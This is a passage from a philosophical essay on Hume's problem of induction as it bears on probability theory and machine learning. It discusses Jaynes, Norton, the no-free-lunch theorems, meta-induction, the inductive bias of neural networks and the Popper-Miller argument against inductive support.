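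$$p(\text{law} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2} \times 1}{\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{n+1}} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes, the law has a probability of 11/12, which is what Laplace's rule gives for success in the next case alone. The probability that the next case succeeds is now 143/144, because it will probably succeed even if the law is false. A single failure reduces the probability of the law to 0.

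Costa objects that Jeffreys solved the mathematical problem but not the logical one, because the data do not justify giving the law a prior probability of 1/2. The choice of prior matters a good deal. With a prior of 1/1,000, the law's probability after ten successes would be about 0.01, and it would take 998 successes in a row to raise it to 1/2.

### The poorly informed robot

Jaynes was not troubled by the reasoner who never learns. In a chapter on repeated experiments, he describes a "poorly informed robot" that knows only the number of trials and the number of possible results of each. It has no reason to favour any sequence of results, so it considers them all equally probable. If the trials are rolls of a six-sided die and the first thousand all give a six, the robot still gives a six a probability of 1/6 on the next roll.

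Jaynes thinks the robot is reasoning correctly, because it has no information that the trials are related. The first could be a throw of a die in London and the second a choice of hat in Lima, and it would be a mistake to infer anything about the hat from the die. People find the robot's answer absurd because they imagine repeated throws of one die, which is information the robot doesn't have.

On this view, an inductive rule expresses prior information, and there is no general rule because people start with different information. Three people with different prior information who see ten red balls drawn in a row can reasonably give very different answers about the color of the eleventh.

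| What the reasoner knew beforehand | Probability that the eleventh ball is red |
|---|---|
| A toss of a fair coin decides the colour of each ball | 1/2 |
| Each ball goes back into the bag after the draw, and every proportion of red balls is equally plausible | 11/12 |
| The bag held ten red and ten black balls, and none goes back | 0 |

This explains why philosophers have failed to find the rules of good induction. John Vickers, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on induction that preceded Henderson's, found no agreed set of rules and no serious prospect of one, and Jaynes would not have expected one. The same point makes Jaynes's theory depend heavily on how a reasoner turns information into a prior. He considered the principles for doing this to be half of probability theory as needed in practice, and Cox's theorem does not supply them. His own principles did not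 fully resolve the problem of the wine and water mixture. *Hume, Induction*, a thesis on attempts to justify induction by probability, calls an argument based on Jaynes's treatment of such problems perhaps the "last best hope" of the whole approach, but finds the argument's presuppositions open to the same doubts that Hume raised.

### Writing the information into the premise

The formula in Van Horn's theorem uses the equal measure that Carnap rejected. So if the premise is only that there will be eleven trials, the probability of success on the eleventh is still 1/2 after ten successes. Carnap expected the meanings of the words to determine the right measure, whereas Van Horn requires us to state any relevant prior information in the premise.

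One premise that gives Laplace's rule describes a shelf with a million places. A marker stands at one of them, and each trial also has a place. A trial succeeds if its place is to the left of the marker. With so many places we can ignore ties, so the marker and the eleven trials are each furthest to the right in 1/12 of the truth assignments. All eleven trials succeed when the marker is furthest to the right, so they all succeed in 1/12 of the assignments. By the same reasoning, the first ten all succeed in 1/11 of them. The probability of an eleventh success after ten is therefore 1/12 divided by 1/11, which is 11/12. Thomas Bayes used a similar device, with balls on a table, in the essay that introduced his theorem.

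We have now obtained learning from a measure that seemed to exclude it, without using uneven weights. But our premise is that a single fixed marker governs every trial. We are therefore assuming that the eleventh trial has something in common with the first ten, and Hume would ask what evidence we have that the marker will not move.

### Does coherence dissolve the problem?

Costa argues that Jaynes's approach dissolves Hume's problem. Costa writes that we should ask, "Given what we know, what is the most consistent assignment of plausibility?" instead of asking why the future should resemble the past. On this view, induction only requires us to keep our beliefs coherent as evidence arrives, not to prove that nature is uniform.

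Costa's proposal does not work, because a reasoner who never learns is also perfectly coherent, and 11/12 is no more consistent than 1/2. If Costa replies that what we know about the world favours 11/12, he is relying on knowledge that came from earlier experience. His complaint that Jeffreys had merely moved the problem into the choice of prior applies equally to his own proposal.

Costa also mentions theorems showing that Bayesian reasoners converge on the truth, or on the best approximation among the hypotheses they consider. These theorems are important, but they apply only if the reasoner's prior leaves room for the truth. The equal measure on descriptions leaves no room for a world in which 90 per cent of ravens are black, so someone who uses it will get no closer to 90 per cent, however many ravens they observe.

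Howson thinks that Bayesian probability is "a logic of induction which does not justify induction". Deductive logic does not justify its premises either, and nobody considers that a defect. Given a scientist's starting assumptions about what is plausible, the rules of probability lead soundly to conclusions about unobserved cases. No further argument justifies those assumptions, though they may still be true.

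Many people reply to Hume that physics predicts some quantities to many decimal places, and that this would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Howson rejects this argument. By the odds form of Bayes's theorem, an accurate prediction can multiply the odds of a theory by a million, but if the prior odds were one to a billion, the theory is still probably false. To conclude that it is true, we need a prior that was not too low.

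In *No Place to Stand*, Norton goes further and argues that no calculus of induction can supply its own starting point. He proves that, for a large class of calculi, no initial state can be free of all opinion about the world if evidence is to make any difference.

The proof combines two conditions. Logical relations among propositions alone must determine how strongly each supports the others, and describing the possibilities in finer detail must eventually stop changing those strengths. Suppose we begin with "all ten ravens are black" and "at least one is not". Logic gives us no reason to treat them differently, so each gets 1/2. If we split the second possibility according to which raven is the first that is not black, there are eleven possibilities, and the probability that all ten are black falls to 1/11. If we list every combination of black and non-black ravens, it falls to 1/1,024.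 It rises again if we split "all ten are black" into enough cases, for instance by where the ravens are sitting. Only a trivial calculus, in which all support is the same, satisfies both conditions. We can stop at the level of description we find natural, as Carnap did when he counted totals rather than combinations, but Norton replies that choosing where to stop brings in an opinion from outside the calculus.

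Norton concludes that facts about each subject, not general rules, justify the inductions we make in it. For example, we know from chemistry that one sample of copper is a good guide to others. Norton describes well how scientists argue, but his facts rest on earlier inductions, so he faces the same regress as Sober.

Although Jaynes, Howson and Norton reach different conclusions, all three hold that the information someone starts with determines what that person may infer, and none shows how to get that initial information from observation alone. Probability theory therefore turns Hume's question into one about how to justify the prior, which it does not answer. It does let us see exactly what a given inference assumes and how much the assumption contributes. Premise 2 of the argument about machines therefore needs a qualification. The rules of probability are the correct rules for updating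 a prior, but a machine that follows them will learn nothing from data unless its prior connects the cases it has seen with those it has not.

### No free lunch for learning machines

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved similar results about learning methods, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and either smells or doesn't, which makes eight kinds. In this example, the kind determines whether the oatmeal is tasty. A learning method predicts whether the untried kinds are tasty, given the verdicts on those we have tried.

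Suppose we have tried five kinds and liked them all. There are eight ways to label the remaining three as liked or not liked. One method predicts that we will like all three, and a perverse method predicts that we will like none of them.

| Of the three untried kinds | Number of labellings | Errors if we predict that all are tasty | Errors if we predict that none is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are tasty | 1 | 0 | 3 |
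| Two are tasty | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One is tasty | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| None is tasty | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Over the eight labellings, each method makes 12 errors, an average of 1.5. A mixed prediction, a sophisticated neural network and a coin toss would also average 1.5, because whatever we predict for a given kind is right in four labellings and wrong in the other four. Averaging this way treats all labellings as equally probable, as Carnap's equal measure did in the raven example.

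Schurz proves a version for methods that predict the next symbol in a string of zeros and ones. For any such method, each possible record of right and wrong predictions fits exactly one string. Of the 1,024 strings of length ten, every method therefore gets all ten symbols right on one string, nine right on ten strings and five right on 252. Even a method that always predicts whichever symbol has been rarer so far, choosing 0 in a tie, gets every symbol right on 0101010101. The philosopher Roger White had hoped to justify induction by arguing that it succeeds on far more strings than it fails on, but Schurz's theorem rules this out for any particular method.

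The tie depends on scoring methods by the number of errors they make. Under cross-entropy, the loss developers use to train most networks, a confident wrong answer adds more loss than a confident right answer removes. On random binary labels, a method that always gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.69, while one that gives 0.9 to one answer each time has an average loss of about 1.2. If every labelling were equally probable, the best policy would be to give both answers 0.5 every time.

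### What the theorems show about real methods

Wolpert put the result provocatively, saying that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Developers of the spam filter, for example, might train several models and keep the one that does best on emails they have held back, which is a simple form of cross-validation. Keeping the model that does *worst* on those emails would be anti-cross-validation, and by the theorem it does equally well on average. Wolpert later applied the same reasoning to scientists in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). If two scientists choose between hypotheses in different ways, we have no reason prior to experience to prefer one's choice to the other's.

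Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers critics who say the theorem assumes a completely random universe, in which nobody can learn. He argues that they misunderstand the theorems, which are a tool for comparing methods and do not assume that the world is random. Methods also perform equally well on average over all possible priors, instead of all labellings. Loosely speaking, method A beats method B on as many priors as B beats A. He also shows that on some priors anti-cross-validation does better than guessing while cross-validation does worse. To defend a method, it is therefore not enough to say that the real world is not random; one must also say in what way it is not random and why that suits the method.

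Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over all priors gives each of them equal weight, and that this needs as much justification as giving equal weight to every labelling did. I think each side is right that the other overstates its case. A tie under an arbitrary average does not show that cross-validation and its opposite are equally reasonable, but nobody can show that one is more reasonable than the other without assuming something about the world.

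Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep the weaker conclusion, which needs no average, that any method working from data alone will fail in some situation where another would have succeeded. Hilary Putnam had proved a result of this kind in 1963, as Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Universal Prediction*. For any computer program that predicts sequences of two symbols, we can construct a sequence in which the next symbol is always the one the program rates less probable. The program gets every symbol wrong, but a second program can predict the sequence perfectly by running the first and reversing its answers.

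Putnam was arguing against Carnap, who thought that a machine could calculate how strongly given evidence supports a given hypothesis, although he did not believe that it could invent theories. A machine can do that calculation once somebody has chosen a probability measure, but Putnam's argument shows that no computable measure will lead to good predictions for every sequence that a computer could produce.

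For this reason, Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer to think of a learning method as having two inputs, the data and a model that expresses what the user assumes about the problem. Suppose we assume that only smell can affect whether oatmeal is tasty. Then four rules are possible: all bowls are tasty, none are, only the smelly ones are, or only the ones that don't smell are. Four of the eight kinds of bowl smell and four do not, so any five kinds must include at least one of each. Once we have tried five kinds, we know which rule is true and can label the other three kinds without error. The perverse method, which reverses our predictions, gets all three wrong. We can therefore prove that one method is better than the other given the model, and theorems about realistic methods give guarantees of the same type.

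This shows that the no-free-lunch theorems do not make all methods equally good in practice. We would still have to learn from other bowls of oatmeal whether smell is all that matters.

### Following whatever has worked

Schurz agrees that nobody can prove that induction is reliable, but argues that we can prove something weaker and still useful. He proposes meta-induction, which applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. We record how well each available method has done, then predict an average of their predictions, giving more weight to the more successful methods. In the long run, this strategy does at least as well as the best available method, whatever happens in the world and even if that method is clairvoyance.

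For ten methods and a thousand predictions scored from 0 to 1, one standard choice of weights guarantees meta-induction an average score within about 0.034 of the best method's, whatever the sequence of events. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because if every sequence is equally probable, the sequences on which meta-induction gains a lasting advantage have a total probability of zero.

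Schurz then argues that ordinary induction has so far been more successful than its rivals, so a meta-inductivist should now rely on it. He thinks this avoids Hume's circle, because the justification of meta-induction did not rest on experience.

Wolpert accepts the mathematics of meta-induction but not the claim that it solves Hume's problem. Meta-induction also does no better than guessing when its performance is averaged over all sequences. Its advantage appears only when we compare it with a rival on each sequence separately, where it is never far behind and sometimes far ahead. In conventional Bayesian decision theory, such a comparison is no reason to prefer a method. Wolpert adds that scientists work with only a few theories at a time and seldom switch, whereas meta-induction's guarantees assume constant revision.

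Wolpert also criticises Schurz for preferring, in a book, a prior that is even over frequencies, like Laplace's, to one that is even over sequences. He points out that statistical physics assigns equal probabilities to the detailed arrangements of a system, and that thousands of experiments have confirmed its predictions. In the article, Schurz says more cautiously that there is no objective answer as to which prior is more natural. The physics supports that caution, because the experiments are good evidence about magnets and gases but do not show which prior to use for ravens.

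Meta-induction justifies a policy without assuming anything about nature, which is more than the other replies to Hume achieve. But it guarantees only that the policy will not do much worse in the long run than the best available method. If all the available methods are useless, their weighted average will be too. Nor does the guarantee make it probable that the next loaf will nourish us.

### Where a neural network's inductive bias comes from

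A machine that learns must therefore have an inductive bias, a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data. In a Bayesian program the bias is in an explicit prior, but an ordinary neural network has no such prior, and limited capacity does not explain its bias either. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned to reproduce them. A network that can fit any labels could fit the true ones and still classify new images arbitrarily, but in practice networks often classify new images well.

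Part of the explanation is that many settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviour usually corresponds to more settings. For example, a network with one unit and two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 if *ax* + *by* + *c* is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. If each of the parameters *a*, *b* and *c* can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Sixteen rules could relate two such inputs to an output, and the settings are spread very unequally among them.

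| Rule | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 12 |
| Always output 1 | 4 |
| Eleven other rules, such as "*x* and *y*" or "*x* or *y*" | 1 each |
| The remaining three, including "exactly one of *x* and *y*" | 0 |

Suppose we try settings of the network at random and keep those that fit the data, which show output 0 for every input except *x* = *y* = 1, which we have not seen. Two of the sixteen possible rules fit, "always output 0" and "*x* and *y*", so if all rules were equally probable, the fourth output would be 0 with probability 1/2. But twelve of the thirteen settings that fit the data always output 0, so the probability of another 0 is 12/13. The network generalises from three cases to a fourth although nobody gave it a prior over rules.

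The same bias can cause errors. If the true rule is "exactly one of *x* and *y*", the first three outputs are 0, 1 and 1, and only the setting for "*x* or *y*" fits them, so the network always gets the fourth case wrong.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied this effect in much larger networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used rules with seven yes-or-no inputs, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such rules. They treated the share of random parameter settings that produce a rule as its prior, and combined this with how well each rule fits the data. The resulting posterior closely predicted which rules networks reached through ordinary training. When they started networks with larger random parameters, the preference for simple rules weakened, and the networks generalised less well on simple targets.

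The number of possible rules grows exponentially with their complexity, but Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of each rule falls at a rate that cancels this growth. Simple rules as a group can therefore be about as probable as the far more numerous complicated ones. Carnap's 1950 measure worked similarly, giving each total the same probability however many descriptions shared it. In a smaller example from Norton, ten simple hypotheses share half the probability and a hundred complicated ones share the other half. A simple one then starts out ten times as probable as a complicated one, and stays so if both fit the evidence equally well. But Norton points out that probability theory doesn't require us to divide the probability between groups. In a network, the design and the initial parameters determine the division.

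Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. The network can represent almost any rule but favours simple ones among those that fit the data, so it can still learn a complicated rule when no simple one fits. Wilson argues that other flexible models behave the same way and that older theories of generalisation can explain this behaviour.

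A preference for simplicity helps only where the truth is simple in the relevant sense. Teney and colleagues tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by having a program search for alternatives to the standard activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its inputs. For images, the best function it found was almost the same as the standard ones. For several other tasks, including some with tables of data, functions that favoured more complicated rules did better. The no-free-lunch theorems would lead one to expect this. Developers settled on the standard designs because they had worked on earlier problems, but that is a reason to expect them to work on the next one only if we already accept induction.

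## Popper and Miller's argument against inductive support

With Laplace's prior, ten black ravens in a row make it more probable that the eleventh will be black. Karl Popper accepted such calculations but denied that they were examples of induction. In 1983 he and the philosopher David Miller published a two-page proof in *Nature* that was meant to show that no such calculation is inductive, whatever the hypothesis, evidence or prior. If they were right, evidence never supports the part of a conclusion that goes beyond it, and premise 1 describes something nobody can do by following the rules of probability.

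### Science without induction

Popper started from Hume's problem but argued that justifying induction leads to an infinite regress rather than a circle. As Norton (2024) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Popper argued that anyone who infers a law of nature from observations needs a principle of induction. That principle is itself a general claim about the world, so justifying it from experience requires a higher principle, and so on without end. Popper decided to do without induction. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's criticism but kept induction, comparing us to a man who casts his net in unknown waters because he will certainly catch nothing if he doesn't.

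On Popper's account, a scientist guesses a theory, deduces predictions from it and tests them. A false prediction refutes the theory by deduction alone. A theory that passes is "corroborated", which means only that it has survived severe tests so far. Popper's model example was Einstein's general relativity, which predicted how the sun would bend starlight before astronomers measured the effect during the eclipse of 1919.

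Popper also thought that scientists should look for theories that say a great deal, and the more a theory says, the less probable it is. According to *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020), Popper gave general laws a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. But this argument does not affect anyone who gives a law a prior probability of 1/2, as Jeffreys did. The 1983 proof is more ambitious because it works with any prior.

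Norton objects that scientists do use induction, most visibly when they defend their work. When the US National Academy of Sciences answered religious critics of evolution, it mentioned testable predictions, but it built its case by listing the evidence and explaining what each item supports. Popper's view also has an awkward practical consequence. He wrote that there can be no good reasons for expecting a theory to be a successful choice in practice, in a passage that Miller quotes in *Machine Guessing* while defending him. An engineer who prefers a well-tested theory of bridges to an untested one seems to assume that there are such reasons.

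### The proof

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, wrote that their argument "strikes us both as pretty", and it is certainly short. They measure the support that evidence *e* gives a hypothesis *h* by the change in its probability:

$$s(h \mid e) = p(h \mid e) - p(h)$$

In the earlier weather example, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6, so clouds support rain by 0.3. This support is inductive because clouds do not entail rain.

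The proof begins by splitting *h* into two parts, "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not *e*". Together, the parts are equivalent to *h*, because both are true if *h* is true, and one is false if *h* is false, since *e* and "not *e*" cannot both be true. In the rain example, rain implies clouds, so "rain or clouds" is equivalent to "it is cloudy", and the other part is "it will rain or the sky is clear".

Next, the support for the two parts adds up to the support for *h*. The probabilities of any two propositions add up to the probability that both are true plus the probability that at least one is. Both parts are true exactly when *h* is, and at least one of them is always true, so

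$$p(h \text{ or } e) + p(h \text{ or not } e) = p(h) + 1$$

The same equation holds when every probability is conditional on *e*. Subtracting the first version from the second removes the 1 and leaves

$$s(h \mid e) = s(h \text{ or } e \mid e) + s(h \text{ or not } e \mid e)$$

The first part follows from *e*, so its probability rises to 1, and its support is 1 − *p*(*h* or *e*), which is never negative. The second part is false only when *e* is true and *h* is false, so its prior is 1 − *p*(*e*)(1 − *p*(*h* | *e*)). Once we know *e*, it is true exactly when *h* is, so its posterior is *p*(*h* | *e*). The difference is

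$$s(h \text{ or not } e \mid e) = -(1 - p(h \mid e))(1 - p(e))$$

Neither bracket can be negative, so this support is never positive. It is zero only if *e* was already certain or makes *h* certain.

| Proposition | Before we see clouds | After we see clouds | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| It is cloudy | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| It will rain or the sky is clear | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

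The probability in the last row falls because "it will rain or the sky is clear" is true on 80 mornings out of 100, but the sky is clear on 50 of those 80, and seeing clouds rules out all 50.

Popper and Miller call "*h* or not *e*" the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, because it is the least we have to add to the first part, "*h* or *e*", to get *h* back. They conclude that evidence supports only what it entails and counts against everything else. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about how to describe the two parts.

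### Is the first part's support deductive?

Donald Gillies defended the argument in 1986 by saying that *e* can give "*h* or *e*" only deductive support, since "*h* or *e*" follows from *e*. Any inductive support would then have to be in the other part, where it is never positive. *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument* (Townsend, 1989) criticised this idea of a deductive part. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains that, as Townsend saw, evidence would then give deductive support even to hypotheses that it refutes. Suppose one morning in ten is clear and frosty, and half of all mornings are cloudy. Clouds refute "this morning is clear and frosty", but they raise the probability of "clear and frosty, or cloudy" from 0.6 to 1. On Gillies's view, the refuted hypothesis would therefore receive 0.4 of deductive support.

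Ellery Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, makes a similar point with two sets of probabilities.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of *h* and *e* | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of *e* without *h* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of *h* without *e* | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of neither | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Support for *h* | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 |
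| Support for "*h* or *e*" | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Support for "*h* or not *e*" | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |

The total is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 in the first example and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 in the second. Two people with different priors could be considering the same *h* and *e*, so the deductive relations are identical. The countersupport is identical too. Yet the evidence supports *h* for one person and counts against it for the other, so the difference must come from something other than deduction or countersupport.

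Eells argues that the support for "*h* or *e*" is not purely deductive. Deduction guarantees that the probability of "*h* or *e*" ends at 1, but the size of the increase depends on its starting probability, which logic does not determine. This support also comes in degrees, whereas entailment does not. Eells concludes that Popper and Miller confused purely deductive support with support for something that happens to follow from the evidence.

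Let *e* be "the first raven is black" and *h* be "the second raven is black". We can compare Laplace's prior with the prior of the reasoner who never learns.

| Support for | Laplace's prior | The reasoner who never learns |
|---|---|---|
| The second raven is black | 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 |
| At least one of the two is black | 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 |
| The second is black or the first is not | 2/3 − 5/6 = −1/6 | 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 |

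The last row is negative in both columns, although only one of these reasoners learns from experience. We therefore cannot use the row's sign to tell whether a reasoner is learning.

However, Intellectual Mathematics points out that Popper and Miller do not need to call the support for the first part deductive. If "*h* or not *e*" is everything in *h* that goes beyond the evidence, they can say that inductive support is never positive, whatever we call the rest. Eells's examples do not refute that claim.

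### What goes beyond the evidence?

In letters to Nature in 1984, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the statistician I. J. Good discussed other ways of dividing a hypothesis, and Jeffrey denied that "*h* or not *e*" is the part that goes beyond *e*. Good later called it suspicious that part of every hypothesis should follow from any evidence, even evidence that refutes the hypothesis.

Intellectual Mathematics defends Popper and Miller against Good's complaint with an example from geometry. Suppose we learn that Euclid's parallel postulate is false of physical space but his other axioms are true. This evidence refutes Euclidean geometry as a whole, but we would naturally say that it supports the other axioms.

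But the same example shows what is wrong with the definition. Pythagoras's theorem belongs to Euclidean geometry and clearly goes beyond the other axioms. It follows neither from the first part, which consists of those axioms alone, nor from the second, which is only the claim that the parallel postulate is true if the other axioms are. We need both parts together to prove it.

Similarly, "it will rain" does not follow from "it is cloudy" alone or from "it will rain or the sky is clear" alone, only from the two together. The prediction of rain goes beyond the evidence of clouds in the ordinary sense, and the clouds double its probability. Popper and Miller acknowledged such examples in 1987 but replied that finding a better definition was a problem for people who believe in induction. Several philosophers tried to find one, and in 1994 Howson and Allan Franklin reported that the original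 definition had been almost uniformly rejected.

Popper and Miller chose "*h* or not *e*" because it and *e* share no consequences except tautologies, so they thought no deductive connection could contaminate the support. They call two such propositions deductively independent. As *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* points out, a proposition can be deductively independent of *e* only if "not *e*" entails it. Such a proposition is true in every case that *e* rules out, so learning *e* can never make it more probable.

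This condition excludes the predictions that the problem of induction is about. "The last loaf was nourishing" and "the next loaf will be nourishing" both entail "at least one of these loaves is nourishing", so they are not deductively independent. By Popper and Miller's standard, a prediction about the next loaf does not purely go beyond the evidence. This is the decisive objection, because the negative sign comes from their definition and has no bearing on whether past loaves are evidence about future ones.

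Other divisions give different results. We could add only the clear and frosty mornings to the rainy ones, instead of all the clear ones. The hypothesis of rain then divides into two claims. The first, "it is not both clear and frosty", follows from the clouds, and its probability rises from 0.9 to 1. The second, "it will rain, or it is clear and frosty", does not follow from the clouds, and its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022), a blog post, describes a family of such divisions and credits Isaac Levi with pointing one out in 1984.

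Popper and Miller argued in 1987 that inductive support should be the same for any two propositions that are equivalent given the evidence. This would let them treat the support for "*h* or not *e*" as the inductive support for *h* itself. Intellectual Mathematics tests the principle on a refuted hypothesis. Given clouds, "clear and frosty" and "clear" are both false and therefore equivalent, but the probability of the first falls by 0.1 and that of the second by 0.5. If the inductive support is −0.5 for both, the deductive support that clouds give "clear and frosty" must again be 0.4.

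Michael Redhead noticed in 1985 that the argument relies on the fact that evidence can support a hypothesis while counting against something the hypothesis entails. Clouds support rain but count against "rain or a clear sky", which follows from rain. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* argues that the theorem is only this fact in another form. If the support for two parts of a hypothesis adds up to the support for the whole, and one part gains more than the whole, the other must lose support, however we measure it. This is harmless, because "rain or a clear sky" starts out more probable than rain and never becomes less probable than it.

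Lee Kelly, on the blog Critical Rationalism, objects that probabilities cannot be degrees of confidence, because the same evidence can raise the probabilities of two contradictory propositions. Clouds do raise the probability of both rain and "cloudy but dry", the second from 0.2 to 0.4. But confidence behaves this way too. A detective who clears one of three suspects has more reason to suspect each of the other two.

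The 1983 theorem has sometimes been confused with the Miller-Popper paradox, Miller's earlier argument that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Eyre (2023) discusses the earlier argument in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* and warns readers not to confuse the two.

### Hypotheses that fit equally well

Popper restated his case and added further proofs in *The Non-existence of Probabilistic Inductive Support* (1985) because "some knowledgeable people remained unconvinced". Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, simplifies one of these proofs, which compares "all swans are white" with "all swans are violet, except in Austria, where they are white". Both hypotheses entail that Austrian swans are white, so both have a likelihood of 1 when we observe white swans in Austria, and Bayes's theorem multiplies their probabilities by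 the same factor. If the first was a thousand times as probable as the second before the observation, it is still a thousand times as probable afterwards.

The result is narrower than Masrani's conclusion that probabilistic induction is impossible. Evidence cannot favour one hypothesis over another that predicted it equally well, though it can favour both over hypotheses that predicted it less well. Observing one white swan in Hungary would refute the violet hypothesis. Until then, only the prior favours the sensible hypothesis. This agrees with the lesson Howson drew from Hume.

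Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, take these arguments as reasons to seek an alternative to probability. They use possibility measures, in which "A or B" is exactly as possible as the more possible of the two. Each hypothesis also has a lower probability, which starts at zero and measures how strongly the evidence excludes the hypothesis's negation. After ten successes in ten trials, the hypothesis that the success rate is at least 0.733 has a lower probability of about 0.95, and so does the corresponding "*h* or not *e*". The lower probability of "*h* or not *e*" can therefore rise, whereas its ordinary probability always falls in Popper and Miller's proof. This result is weaker than it seems, because a number that starts at zero cannot fall. The method also assumes that every trial has the same success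 rate, which is the kind of assumption Hume questioned.

### What the argument means for learning machines

*An exchange with Bruce Nielson* discusses a dilemma: machine learning appears to be induction and works well, but Popper claimed to have disproved induction, so either his disproof also applies to machine learning or he was wrong. Gillies later came to think that successes in artificial intelligence count against Popper, but Miller disagrees. He accepts that learning machines may be impressive engineering, but holds that they either guess or apply procedures that somebody guessed would suit the task.

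If Popper and Miller's argument were sound, it would not change any number a learning machine calculates. A spam filter would give the next email the same probability of being spam and would be right just as often. We would only have to stop saying that earlier emails inductively support that probability. The same would apply to a policeman or scientist who followed the rules of probability, so the argument could not by itself show that people reason and machines do not. Masrani claims that people discover general laws and the probability calculus cannot, but that claim is about where hypotheses come from, not whether evidence supports them.

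The argument fails, so it does not refute premise 1. Much of Miller's description of learning machines can still be true. A network's inductive bias serves as a guess, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between two networks that fit them equally well. Testing a spam filter on emails held back from training is also an attempt to refute it. A Bayesian can accept all of this and add that passing such a test makes the filter more likely to be right about the next email, provided that the prior connects the test emails with future ones.

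## New hypotheses and causes

Testing a spam filter on emails held back from training can show that it is wrong, but someone still has to think of a better one. Bayes's theorem has a similar limit, because it moves probability only among hypotheses already on a list. Critics also say that updating on observations cannot establish what causes what. If they are right on both points, a machine could follow the rules of probability perfectly and still be unable to do much of what scientists do.

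### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose the factory inspector takes ten items from one unidentified engine and all ten are faulty. Engines A and C have fault rates of 0.04 and engine B has a rate of 0.02. The posteriors are about 0.25 for A, 0.75 for C and 0.0005 for B, which are coherent but useless. An engine with a fault rate of 0.04 would produce ten faulty items in a row about once in 95 trillion attempts, so a sensible inspector would suspect that something had broken.

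If the list had included "the engine has broken and spoils everything", even with a prior of one in a million, its posterior would now be within a hundred-millionth of 1. But updating cannot add a missing hypothesis to the list. Jaynes acknowledged this in his book, writing that the robot "has no creative imagination". Jaynes (1990) ranked conceiving the right hypothesis far above mathematical skill, and counted Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein among his heroes for doing this.

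Many philosophers of science thought that logic had nothing to contribute to the discovery of new hypotheses. As Sterkenburg recounts, Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", in which scientists think of a theory, from the "context of justification", in which they assess it, and the logical empiricists tried to formalise only justification.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought there was a logic of discovery. In his example from 1878, we find some white beans on a table next to a bag we know holds only white beans, and we guess that the beans came from the bag. Peirce later called this kind of inference abduction. It starts from a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so we have some reason to suspect that A is true.

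This is Jaynes's weak syllogism with surprise added. As in the policeman example, the less we expected C, the more it raises the plausibility of A. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the premises, so anyone who reasons this way must have thought of A beforehand. We can therefore use Peirce's pattern to judge when to take a guess seriously, but not to come up with one.

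### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch follows Popper in rejecting induction. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that knowledge grows when people create explanations and criticise them. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but a different goddess with a different grievance would have explained it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains why the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons, and it would be hard to substitute another cause.

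In a 2012 essay on artificial intelligence, Deutsch recalled seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began, without exception, with "19". He was not surprised when the first two digits changed to "20". On the last day of 1999, Laplace's rule, applied to 10,000 days whose year began with "19", would have given a probability of 10,001/10,002 that the next day's year would too.

This works only against a reasoner who looks at just the digits. A Bayesian who considers the hypothesis that people number years in order will be almost certain of the change. Deutsch would ask where that hypothesis came from, which Bayes's theorem does not explain.

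Deutsch also argues that a theory's value cannot be a probability. The probabilities of a theory and its negation add up to 1, but "the Sun is not powered by nuclear fusion" explains nothing. That is true, but Bayesians use probability to measure how likely a theory is to be true, and they can also value how much it explains. Deutsch's objection is much stronger as a point about where theories come from than as a reason not to give them probabilities.

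### Checking the model from outside

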